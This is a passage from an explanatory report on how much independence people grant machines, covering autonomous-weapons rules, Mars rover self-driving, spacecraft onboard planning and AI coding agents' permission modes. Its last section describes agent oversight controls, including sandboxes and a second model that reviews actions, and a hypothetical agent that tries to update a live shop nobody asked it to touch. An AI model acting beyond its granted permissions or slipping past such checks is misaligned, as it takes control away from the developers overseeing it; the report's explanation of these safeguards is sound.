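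Whether suppliers may set their own limits is also in dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify one without government approval. This approach makes the government the policy author and gives suppliers no veto.

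Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons, on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December, its leaders were still setting deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Other governments use different wording. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control at the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons. "Control" suggests more continuing influence over the weapon than "judgment" does, though the British version leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as the American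 one.

### Drones that lose their radio link

The difference between exercising judgement before a weapon is used and controlling it throughout matters most when operators lose contact with it. CSIS describes the radio link as the critical weakness of today's drones, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. In Ukraine, software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine, and it makes drones less dependent on the link.

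Suppose an operator marks a particular military truck on a drone's video and jamming cuts the link a few seconds later. The directive's classes turn on what the drone does next:

- If it keeps following the marked truck and hits it, it is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.
- If it loses the truck and searches for another of the same model, it is autonomous. The directive states that a model of tank or aircraft is too general to be a specific target group, and the same reasoning applies to trucks.
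- If it breaks off the attack, it makes no new decision about force.

Even in the first case, the operator can no longer change the decision. If the truck stops beside a school bus, an operator with a working link could abort, but the drone can only follow the instructions it carries. The directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the operator's intentions, and otherwise to end it or get more input. A drone without a link can't get more input, so it should then end the attack. A designer can build this in by making each target approval expire after a short time, such as 20 seconds, and apply only within a small area. A longer time limit makes jamming less effective, but the situation is more likely to change after a person last saw it.

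Some drones may go further. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It is safer to conclude that Russia is experimenting with full autonomy in combat, and that outsiders can't easily tell how much each drone decides alone.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

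The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. A fighter pilot has no time to fly a second aircraft by hand, so the pilot has to delegate, much as operators do with IMPACT's plays.

An uncrewed jet could choose its own route, keep formation and search for enemy aircraft, and still be semi-autonomous if the pilot selects every target. The directive doesn't apply to the jet while it is unarmed. If developers add a mode in which the jet selects targets itself, it needs senior review, even if pilots seldom use that mode. It is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it and it uses the mode only to defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles.

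Before take-off, commanders can set the area, the permitted targets and what the jet should do if it loses contact. In flight, the pilot can give it new tasks, approve or refuse an attack and call it back, as long as the link works. Jamming is most likely where the jets would be most useful, so the instructions for lost contact may govern the most dangerous part of a mission.

### Should armed forces delegate the use of force?

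Supporters of delegating more to machines cite speed, jamming and staffing. CSIS estimates that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, which makes it hard to use drones in very large numbers. It also argues that caution puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. CSIS wants US forces to gain experience in training and exercises first. The presidential memorandum says that AI can also make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, but gives no evidence for this.

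Critics doubt that a human supervisor can make up for a poor design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy deception are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The group wants certification before the government awards a contract. In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into friendly fire or civilian harm. Better engineering can't resolve the moral objection that a person should make each decision to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

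The case for delegation is strongest in missile defence, where people are often too slow and the target is a machine. Even there, Patriot's record supports delegation only with strict conditions on when crews use automatic mode. The record offers little support for drones that search for targets on the ground, where civilians and soldiers may use the same roads and vehicles. The Army went wrong with Patriot partly by using logic designed for the edge of space in more crowded airspace, and moving from that airspace to a town would be a bigger change.

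## How does a Mars rover drive itself under ground control?

A Mars rover is always in much the same position as a drone that has lost its radio link. A signal between Earth and Mars can take 20 minutes each way. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero crater in February 2021, drives at up to 4.2 centimetres a second. If someone on Earth spotted a dangerous rock in a picture from the rover and immediately told it to stop, the rover, moving at top speed, would drive about 100 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order.

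The real delay is usually much longer, because the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover, typically gets at most one chance to send commands each sol, or Martian day (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, 2022). The team therefore has to decide before each drive how much the rover may do alone. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) attributes the growth of self-driving, onboard scheduling and automatic choice of science targets on Mars to this delay.

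### From one drive to the next

A planning cycle begins when data from the last drive reach Earth. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe the steps:

1. An analyst checks whether a fault stopped the drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether the pictures show any hazards near the rover. The analyst then declares driving "Go" or "No-Go".
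2. Engineers called rover planners sketch the next drive on a three-dimensional view of the terrain.
3. Software turns the sketch into detailed commands, much as Playbook fills in a play, and the planners simulate and check the result.
4. The team sends the commands. The rover drives, stops, photographs its surroundings and sends back the data for the next cycle.

The team works five days a week, so on Fridays it usually sends a plan for three sols. The planners can study close-up pictures of the ground where the first drive starts, but they don't know exactly where the second and third will start.

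On some weekdays, the data arrive too late for the planners' shift. The planners can then extend the previous drive without knowing where it ended, because the rover records which leg of the route it has reached and resumes from there. In April 2022, Perseverance covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way.

### Driving modes and limits

The planners can choose among five main driving modes:

| Mode | What the rover does | Who chooses the path |
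| --- | --- | --- |
| Directed | Follows commands without processing images | Planners |
| Directed with visual odometry | Also measures its actual movement | Planners |
| Mapping | Also builds a terrain map, but doesn't use it to judge the path | Planners |
| Guarded | Also checks each step against the map and stops if the step is unsafe | Planners |
| AutoNav | Also looks for a safe way around obstacles | The rover, between waypoints it receives from Earth |

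Visual odometry detects wheel slip by tracking terrain features through successive pictures. If the wheels turn far enough to cover a metre but the rover moves only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%.

One drive often combines several modes. The planners typically direct the first 30 metres or less, where they have good pictures. Beyond that, where they know least about the ground, they give the rover the most freedom by switching to AutoNav, with waypoints up to about 120 metres apart.

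The planners also send limits on how far the rover may tilt, how much its wheels may slip, how far its suspension may bend and how late it may drive. They mark keep-out zones on the map. While the rover moves, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and for several others about once a metre.

When the rover reaches a limit, it stops, and its software blocks further driving commands until something clears the fault. For an expected stop, such as running out of time, the planners can include a command that clears the fault automatically. Otherwise the rover waits for people to act. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) counts 169 planned drives in the first 562 sols. Of these, 148 succeeded and 15 ended in unexpected faults. Problems unrelated to driving prevented the rest.

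In 2022, planners adjusted these limits to get the rover across a sand ripple. They had allowed up to 60% slip on a 200-metre drive, but the rover measured 65.5% after 20 metres and stopped, at a spot it had crossed easily four months earlier. They raised the limit to 90%, but the rover stopped again because its average slip over 1.5 metres exceeded a separate limit. The second attempt had brought another wheel close to the top of the ripple, so the planners loosened all the slip limits and continued forward. On the third attempt the rover crossed the ripple, with slip peaking at 78%, and drove 237 metres in all.

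Stopping works as a general response because a parked rover is usually safe, unlike a car stopped in the oncoming lane. Perseverance met an exception early in its mission, when it lowered the helicopter Ingenuity to the ground. The rover had to drive off so that Ingenuity could start charging within 26 hours, or it would not survive the next night. The planners turned off some checks that might cause a false alarm on flat ground. They also let the rover clear certain faults and try again by itself, but not faults that might mean damage.

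### How AutoNav finds a path

AutoNav repeats the same steps throughout a drive:

1. Two cameras on the rover's mast photograph the ground about once a metre. The differences between the two images reveal how far away each point is.
2. The software adds these measurements to a height map of the terrain within 30 metres.
3. It lists possible paths towards the next waypoint and ranks them.
4. It checks the highest-ranked paths for safety. If none passes, it works through the rest of the list, and if no path is safe, the rover stops.
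5. The rover drives along the chosen path while a second computer processes the next images.

The safety check is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. The software on three earlier NASA rovers, Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, enlarged each obstacle on the map and kept the rover out of the enlarged area. This method is simple, but it closes off a lot of ground where rocks are close together. In parts of Jezero, rocks cover 15–20% of the surface. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) proposed checking the wheels and body without enlarging the obstacles, so that a rover can drive with a low rock between its wheels.

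The exact position of each wheel is uncertain, so ACE estimates the lowest and highest points each wheel could reach, as *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains, and uses the worst case. Suppose the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above flat ground and a rock on its path is 35 centimetres high. The rover would normally clear the rock by 25 centimetres, but if the wheels might drop into dips 20 centimetres deep, the clearance could be as little as 5. With a required margin of 10 centimetres, the software would reject the path, even though the rover would probably get through.

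This caution takes computing time. In an *MLNav* (2022) benchmark, 377 checks took about 4.5 seconds on a processor similar to the rover's. Researchers have used machine learning to rank the paths better, so the software finds a safe one sooner. The risk is fairly low because every path still has to pass ACE. A bad ranking can waste time or produce a roundabout route, but it can't get a dangerous path approved.

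Perseverance can usually keep moving during these calculations because a dedicated chip handles much of the image processing. But it has to stop to change the direction of its wheels, since it can't power the steering and driving motors at the same time.

### The driving record

Sojourner, which landed in 1997, measured only 20 points of terrain at each step and drove 104 metres in its whole mission. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could avoid obstacles over longer distances, but paused for about two minutes at each step. Their planners mostly used AutoNav to extend a directed drive by tens of metres. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has a faster computer but pauses for about as long. Its team has made little use of AutoNav, partly because of damage to the rover's wheels. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used AutoNav for less than 7% of their driving.

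Perseverance, unlike earlier rovers, used autonomous navigation for most of its driving. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was Opportunity's 2.4 kilometres in 14 years.

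On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres and passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). AutoNav had assessed the terrain for more than 90% of that distance. The rover's longest drive in one sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025.

These percentages overstate how often the rover chooses its own path, because they include driving in which it only mapped or checked a path that people had planned. In the first 562 sols, 75.6% of the driving was AutoNav, 11.4% was mapping and 1% was guarded driving, for a total of 88%. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes over 90% of the driving up to December 2025 as autonomous, but puts AutoNav at 75.3%. The rover has therefore chosen its own path for about three-quarters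 of the distance, which is still more than ten times the share on earlier missions.

### Sand, and not knowing where you are

AutoNav measures the shape of the ground but not what it is made of, so smooth sand can look like an easy path. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. Perseverance's planners therefore look for sand in orbital images and mark it as a keep-out zone. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes that rovers keep the geometric checks and also learn which ground is hard to cross.

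A keep-out zone protects the rover only if the rover's estimate of its position is accurate. Small errors in visual odometry accumulate, and on a long drive the estimate can be off by as much as 35 metres. The software allows for this by enlarging the zones as the uncertainty grows. A 50-metre-wide corridor between two zones closes once the uncertainty reaches 25 metres. The rover thus loses freedom during a drive even though nobody has changed its instructions.

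This happened in March 2022, when the planners wanted the rover to pass between two craters and had marked both rims as keep-out zones. After the rover had driven about 470 metres over a weekend, the enlarged zones blocked the whole route and it stopped, as the planners had predicted. They used new pictures to work out its position and sent it through the next day.

The rover can now work out its own location. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes software that compares a panorama from the rover's cameras with an orbital map stored on board. The software finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes. When people on Earth match the pictures, this can take a day or more. In a test on data from 264 earlier stops, the software found the right location every time.

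The software runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally used to communicate with Ingenuity. The processor is far faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory isn't protected against radiation and has developed faults. The software therefore avoids the known bad memory and calculates the position more than once. It accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. When it was first used operationally, on 2 February 2026, one run failed because of a memory error and the next two gave identical answers.

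The upgrade removes a common reason for the rover to stop and wait for help. But the method works only where the team has supplied an orbital map, and the first map covered one small area outside the crater. People also still have to mark the sand. JPL's statement that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth therefore seems too strong.

### Drives planned with Claude

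People normally plan the waypoints too. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plan them instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process.

Engineers gave Claude orbital images, data on slopes and information from years of rover driving. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised its plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

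The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. They made only minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

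JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners is true only of the first draft. The planners had to approve the route, so this was roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Their review was more meaningful than the one Patriot crews could make in 2003, because the planners had evidence that the machine lacked and didn't have to decide within a minute.

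The demonstration automated work on Earth without giving the rover more autonomy on Mars. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but not how often it would miss a hazard or whether planners would still review routes as carefully after many drives.

### Why teams grant or withhold independence

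Terrain matters most from day to day. In early 2022, the team had to get Perseverance to an ancient river delta. The direct 2.4-kilometre route crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where the planners expected many sols with less than 50 metres of progress. A 4.8-kilometre route around them suited AutoNav, which could cover 200–250 metres a sol. The team chose the longer route, which the rover finished in 31 sols, using AutoNav for 94.8% of the distance. That high share reflects the planners' choice of route as much as the software's ability.

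Time and energy also limit driving. The motors must be warm before they can run, so the team either uses power to heat them or waits until late morning. Glare from a low Sun spoils the navigation pictures later in the day, and the rover generally has to stand still to communicate. During the 2022 campaign, the team never managed to plan more than 4.25 hours of driving in a sol, even after cutting back on science. On earlier rovers, autonomous driving could be 4 to 10 times slower than directed driving, so using it meant covering much less ground in a day. On Perseverance, AutoNav has averaged 93 metres an hour, compared with 82 for driving along planned paths, though the comparison is rough because people tend to take over on difficult ground.

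The team also needed evidence that each mode was safe. Before releasing the autonomous features, it ran nine tests on Mars, starting with those where a failure could do no harm. At first the rover ran visual odometry and ignored the results. In a test of guarded driving, the team set the hazard threshold so low that the rover treated small, harmless rocks as obstacles. In the final AutoNav test, the goal was behind a large rock, and the rover had to find its own way around. These tests resemble Basich's gated exploration, in which a machine needs permission before it tries a new level of autonomy.

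Even so, the original limits proved too strict for some places. AutoNav was not allowed to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst results in pure sand. This hardly mattered on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024, the rover could not use AutoNav at all because the slopes were steeper and the rocks denser. The team then ran simulations, raised the tilt limit and changed the software. The rover later used AutoNav on slopes of more than 20 degrees.

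The right amount of caution is hard to judge because its drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. Everyone on the team knows that a stopped drive wastes a sol, but when ACE rejects a path, nobody finds out whether the rover would have been damaged there.

Nobody can repair or tow the rover after a mistake, however, and NASA wants it to keep working for more than another decade to support a future mission that would bring its rock samples back to Earth. Maimone and colleagues say this requirement has made the team more conservative about changing the rover's software. When engineers installed a major update on Perseverance in August 2025, they left some new driving features switched off. They had not finished testing those features because they had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for durability tests.

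## How do distant spacecraft plan and choose observations for themselves?

A rover that steers itself around a rock is still following an order to drive somewhere. People on Earth usually also decide what a spacecraft photographs, when it does so and which results it sends home. If they delegate some of these decisions, the spacecraft can work when it would otherwise be waiting for orders, and can observe events that would end before orders arrived.

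ECSS (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, sets out four levels of autonomy for routine operations. The examples here are for a satellite that watches volcanoes:

| Level | How the spacecraft operates | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | Controllers direct it in real time, with a few stored commands for safety | A controller orders a picture as the volcano comes into view |
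| E2 | It runs a schedule of commands written on the ground | Take a picture at 14:05 |
| E3 | Events on board trigger prepared procedures | If the volcano is hotter than a set limit, take three more pictures |
| E4 | It makes and revises its own plan to meet goals | Watch these ten volcanoes, giving priority to any that erupt |

At E2, people know every command and its timing in advance. At E3, they know each possible response but not which ones will run. At E4, they know only the goals and the limits, because the software writes the schedule. The standard covers data storage and faults separately, so a spacecraft that follows a rigid timetable for science can still have a lot of autonomy in handling faults.

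### Safe mode

Fault protection software detects a failure, stops it from spreading and, if possible, restores whatever stopped working. ECSS requires it to handle each failure at the lowest level that can. For example, a data link might retry a failed message before the software switches to a backup. If one level can't fix a failure, the software passes it to the next level up, and the last level is the team on the ground.

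If a failure is too serious to fix on board, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its normal work, switches off nonessential equipment, typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, and waits. The standard recommends that a deep-space mission be able to survive in safe mode for at least ten days longer than its longest solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between the spacecraft and Earth and disrupts radio contact.

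Safe mode gives the software a lot of power for a narrow purpose. The software can cancel a week of observations without anyone's approval, but people then decide when and how to resume, which can be slow. When an anomaly put NASA's Deep Space 1 probe into safe mode on 6 May 1999, its team needed about a week to restore it fully.

People also control the protection itself. Under the European standard, controllers must be able to switch off any autonomous function, apart from passive hardware such as fuses. In normal modes, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it back on. The standard also requires safeguards against accidental changes to these settings, such as making controllers unlock a setting before they change it.

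### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 existed to test 12 new technologies, among them an ion engine and Remote Agent, an AI system that could run the probe from a list of goals. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how its main parts worked together:

1. A planner took the goals for the next stretch of the mission, such as photographing asteroids and running the engine, and produced a schedule with some slack in its timing.
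2. An executive broke each activity down into commands, sent them and checked that they worked.
3. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how the probe's parts should behave. If the two disagreed, it inferred what had failed and recommended a repair.
4. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the probe into a safe state and requested a new plan.

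A model helps because a strange reading can have several causes. If a sensor indicates that a camera is off but the camera is still sending pictures, the sensor is probably at fault. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares this to working out whether a car's warning light means a bad engine or a bad light.

The team had meant to start with a 12-hour run using a plan made on the ground. The safe-mode episode used up that time, so on 17 May 1999 they went straight to a two-day run in which Remote Agent did its own planning. The engineers had arranged for the camera's power switch to appear stuck. When Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off and couldn't, it made a new plan that left the camera on.

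The next morning, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only if the processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, which they had never done in thousands of chances on the ground. Two years earlier, researchers using a model checker had found the same kind of error in the software.

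The probe was in no danger, so the controllers first sent individual commands through the executive to learn more, then ended the run. They found the cause that afternoon and soon had a fix. The project's managers refused to send the fix because it had not been tested enough. But they approved a new six-hour run on the unrepaired software because the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in that time. The team designed and tested the new run overnight.

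In the new run, on 21 May, Remote Agent detected a simulated sensor failure and worked around a stuck thruster by switching to another set. It also correctly stopped the ion engine's start-up because of a real problem, when other software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state.

Remote Agent met all its test objectives, but its developers had chosen the faults it had to diagnose, and it controlled the probe for only about two days. The managers could accept the risk partly because a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, would disable it completely. The deadlock also showed why an outside check is useful, since a stuck planner can't free itself by replanning.

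### A satellite that changes its own schedule

Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, used similar ideas for years. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes software that examined pictures on board for eruptions, floods, melting ice and cloud. After a detection, the software could add a new goal, such as photographing the same place again, which the planner tried to fit into the schedule.

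The planner repaired its existing schedule instead of starting afresh. If a new observation conflicted with an old one, it moved, added or removed activities until no conflicts were left. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, give the times for an event at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, on 7 May 2004:

- 13:40: The satellite photographs Erebus.
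- 14:18–14:47: Its software finds that the volcano has become more active.
- 14:47–15:03: The planner schedules another picture and drops one of Stromboli, an Italian volcano.
- 15:58: The satellite reports the detection at its next contact with the ground.
- 20:10: It photographs Erebus again.

The planner had already dropped the Stromboli picture by the time anyone on Earth heard about the eruption. No one approved that swap, but it followed priorities that scientists had set. The ordinary ground process would have taken 12 to 26 days to get a second picture. Staff could speed it up for an important target, but only with considerable effort.

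Chien and colleagues report that the software increased the scientific return per megabyte sent to Earth a hundredfold and saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs. The hundredfold increase mostly reflects better selection of what to send, and doesn't mean that scientists learned a hundred times as much. For example, an eruption might fill 30 of the 262,144 pixels in a picture, so the satellite could send only those.

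When operators sent commands directly to the satellite, the planning software sometimes detected changes in the satellite's condition that it could not account for, and it could rearrange much of the schedule in response. A system that lets people intervene therefore needs a way to notify its planner when they do.

### How AEGIS chooses rocks

Mars rovers have a similar problem after each drive. A rover may have hours of daylight left at its new location, but scientists can't choose a rock to study until the rover's pictures reach Earth. Curiosity's team sometimes used this time for what JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* calls "blind" targeting, firing the rover's laser without knowing what it would hit. The laser turns a spot of rock less than a millimetre wide into glowing plasma, and the light reveals the rock's chemistry.

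AEGIS, which has no connection with the US Navy's Aegis system, lets the rover pick the target. It ran on Opportunity from 2010, choosing subjects for a camera, and has been in routine use on Curiosity since 2016 and on Perseverance since 2022. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, explain how it works:

1. The rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras.
2. The software looks for sharp edges and joins them into closed outlines, each of which may be a rock.
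3. It measures properties of each outline, including brightness, shape and distance.
4. It discards unsuitable targets, such as rocks beyond the laser's seven-metre range or too close to the rover itself.
5. It ranks the rest by how closely they match the properties the scientists asked for, and points the instrument at the best match.

Suppose the scientists want pale bedrock and the picture contains a pale slab three metres away, a dark loose stone at two metres and a larger pale slab at nine metres. AEGIS would discard the distant slab and rank the nearer slab above the stone. The scientists haven't seen these rocks, but they have decided what makes a rock worth measuring, and they can change those criteria before each drive.

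In *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) report that AEGIS chose the most desired material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. JPL reports a rate above 86% over the system's first four years on Curiosity, compared with less than 20% for blind pointing. The comparison is fair because blind pointing was the realistic alternative, but it doesn't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist with the same pictures.

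By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that during an 83-sol drive across Jezero crater, Perseverance's laser measured 112 rocks and patches of soil, 56 chosen by AEGIS and 56 by the human team.

AEGIS sometimes selects poor targets, such as the pale soil between rocks where rocks are scarce. Once, the Sun was in the picture and the software found no usable target, so the team changed where the camera would point after later drives. These failures waste an observation but don't endanger the rover. AEGIS rules out targets that would point the instrument too near the Sun or the laser at the rover, and the rover's own software checks each command again.

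Scientists review the results afterwards. Once, the measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists wanted, so they moved on without drilling a sample.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

AEGIS uses the time after a drive, while Perseverance's onboard planner tries to reduce wasted time. Until October 2023, people gave each activity a fixed start time. They had to estimate how long the activity and its motor warm-up would take, then add a safety margin. If the work finished early, the rover stayed awake and used power until the next activity was due.

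People still choose the activities and the limits. According to JPL, they specify the lowest and highest permitted battery charge, the charge that must remain for the next plan, and which activities are mandatory or optional, among other things. Within those limits, the planner schedules when the rover heats its motors, sleeps, wakes up and starts each activity. It revises the schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends at an unexpected time.

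Suppose the plan allows 60 minutes for photographs, followed by a drive that must end at a set time. If the rover finishes the photographs in 40 minutes and its motors are warm, the planner can start the drive 20 minutes early. At AutoNav's average speed, that adds roughly 30 metres.

In 2023, Verma and colleagues forecast that the planner would allow up to 20% lower energy use and 25% fewer days for campaigns of driving and arm work. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) found in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that the planner saved about 10% of the output of the rover's nuclear power source in its first year. That is more than 20% of the energy left after essential systems take their share, so the comparison with the forecast depends on which total one uses. About half of the saved energy went to waste, often because the battery was already nearly full.

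The planner also added almost 800 metres of driving that year. It was most useful when something went wrong. After each of two failed sampling attempts, it cancelled the heating and computing for activities that could no longer happen, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The number of days it saved is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the team would have planned under the old system.

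By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien (2025) in *Trusted AI on Mars*. The team had gone back to the old system only for solar conjunction. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other work.

### When nobody can step in

Unlike a rover, which can usually wait for help after a poor choice, NASA's DART spacecraft had no time to wait, because its job was to crash into an asteroid. The target was Dimorphos, about 160 metres across, and the aim was to test whether an impact could change the asteroid's orbit. Software took over the steering about four hours before the impact on 26 September 2022. Signals took about 38 seconds to travel each way between DART and Earth, so the spacecraft moved more than 450 kilometres in the time it took to send a picture and get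 a reply.

DART's camera couldn't distinguish Dimorphos from the larger asteroid it orbits until about an hour before impact, so engineers programmed the software to steer by the larger asteroid first and then switch to Dimorphos. Entering safe mode at the end would have protected nothing, since the spacecraft would either have missed its target or been destroyed anyway.

When OSIRIS-REx collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020, signals between it and Earth took about 18 minutes each way, so its team had given it a map of the hazards around the landing site. As the spacecraft descended, it compared its pictures with stored ones and predicted where it would touch the surface. If that spot was hazardous, it was programmed to back away at a height of about five metres so the team could try again later.

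The spacecraft touched a safe spot. Two days later, pictures showed pieces of the sample escaping from the collector, so the team cancelled its plan to measure the sample and stowed it early. People had set the conditions for the landing and left the last decision to the software, then took over again as soon as they had time to think.

### Satellites that look ahead

Earth Observing-1 could respond to an event only on a later pass. In a July 2025 test of a method called dynamic targeting, JPL had a small satellite, CogniSAT-6, tilt forward and photograph the area it was about to fly over. Onboard software checked the image for clouds and decided whether to photograph the ground below, all in less than 90 seconds. A satellite in low orbit covers about seven kilometres of ground a second, so looking 500 kilometres ahead gives it about 70 seconds to find a target and point its camera.

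Avoiding clouds is a good first use because a mistake wastes only a picture. The same method could search for fires or storms, but the people who set the criteria would then have to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real events. Chien also describes a three-year demonstration, begun in autumn 2024, in which satellites can prompt one another to make observations. It may include up to 50 satellites and other assets.

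### Why mission teams have been cautious

Space missions are expensive, can take years to replace, and offer few chances to learn from failures. Software that writes its own plans is harder to test because engineers can't check every plan it might produce. Remote Agent's developers found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of testing but missed the deadlock.

This partly explains why teams have tended to try such software late in a mission. Earth Observing-1 had already finished its main mission, which Chien and colleagues say allowed it to accept more risk. AEGIS was added to Curiosity three years after the rover landed, and the team gave it more authority in stages over several months before letting it fire the laser. Perseverance's planner took seven years from the start of development to routine use. JPL describes a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which the planner could at first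 change only the timing of activities and later add optional ones.

Caution also means that spacecraft miss measurements they could have made. Most of the evidence for these systems comes from the teams that built them, but several have now run for years. Rebuilding trust after a failure would be harder than extending it slowly. On Perseverance, the main restriction is now often the margin that people add. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans in the planner's first year, 35 ended with the battery more than 90% charged, usually because the team's estimates had been too pessimistic. The energy wasted that year was more than twice what the rover used for driving.

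## How do users set the independence of today's AI agents?

AI coding agents edit files and run commands to complete work that users describe in ordinary language. Two leading examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each have several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. A user can give a coding agent more freedom with a keystroke in the middle of a task, whereas mission teams usually take months or years to do the same for a spacecraft.

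### Permission modes

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that applies a discount twice. The agent has to edit the code, run the tests and push the fix, which means uploading it to the team's shared repository. Suppose it also tries to update the live shop, which the developer didn't ask for. The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *权限*, a guide to permissions in Chinese, imply the following results if the developer hasn't added any rules:

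| Mode | Edit the code | Run the tests | Push the fix | Update the live shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude Code, auto | Goes ahead | Second model normally allows it | Second model normally allows it | Second model should block it |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
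| Codex, ask for approval | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Codex, Auto-review | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Second model decides | Second model decides |
| Codex, full access | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The developer can also start in Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes a fix but edits nothing. The developer can then rewrite the plan, send it back, or approve it and choose a mode for the rest of the work, so one small task can pass through two or three modes.

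Codex asks for permission less often than Claude Code's Manual mode because it relies on a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but its Manual mode asks about most edits and commands even inside the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. In the KAoS policy system's terms, the sandbox limits what the agent can achieve, and the approval policy limits what it may do without permission. Switching from human approval to Auto-review changes who answers the agent's requests but leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

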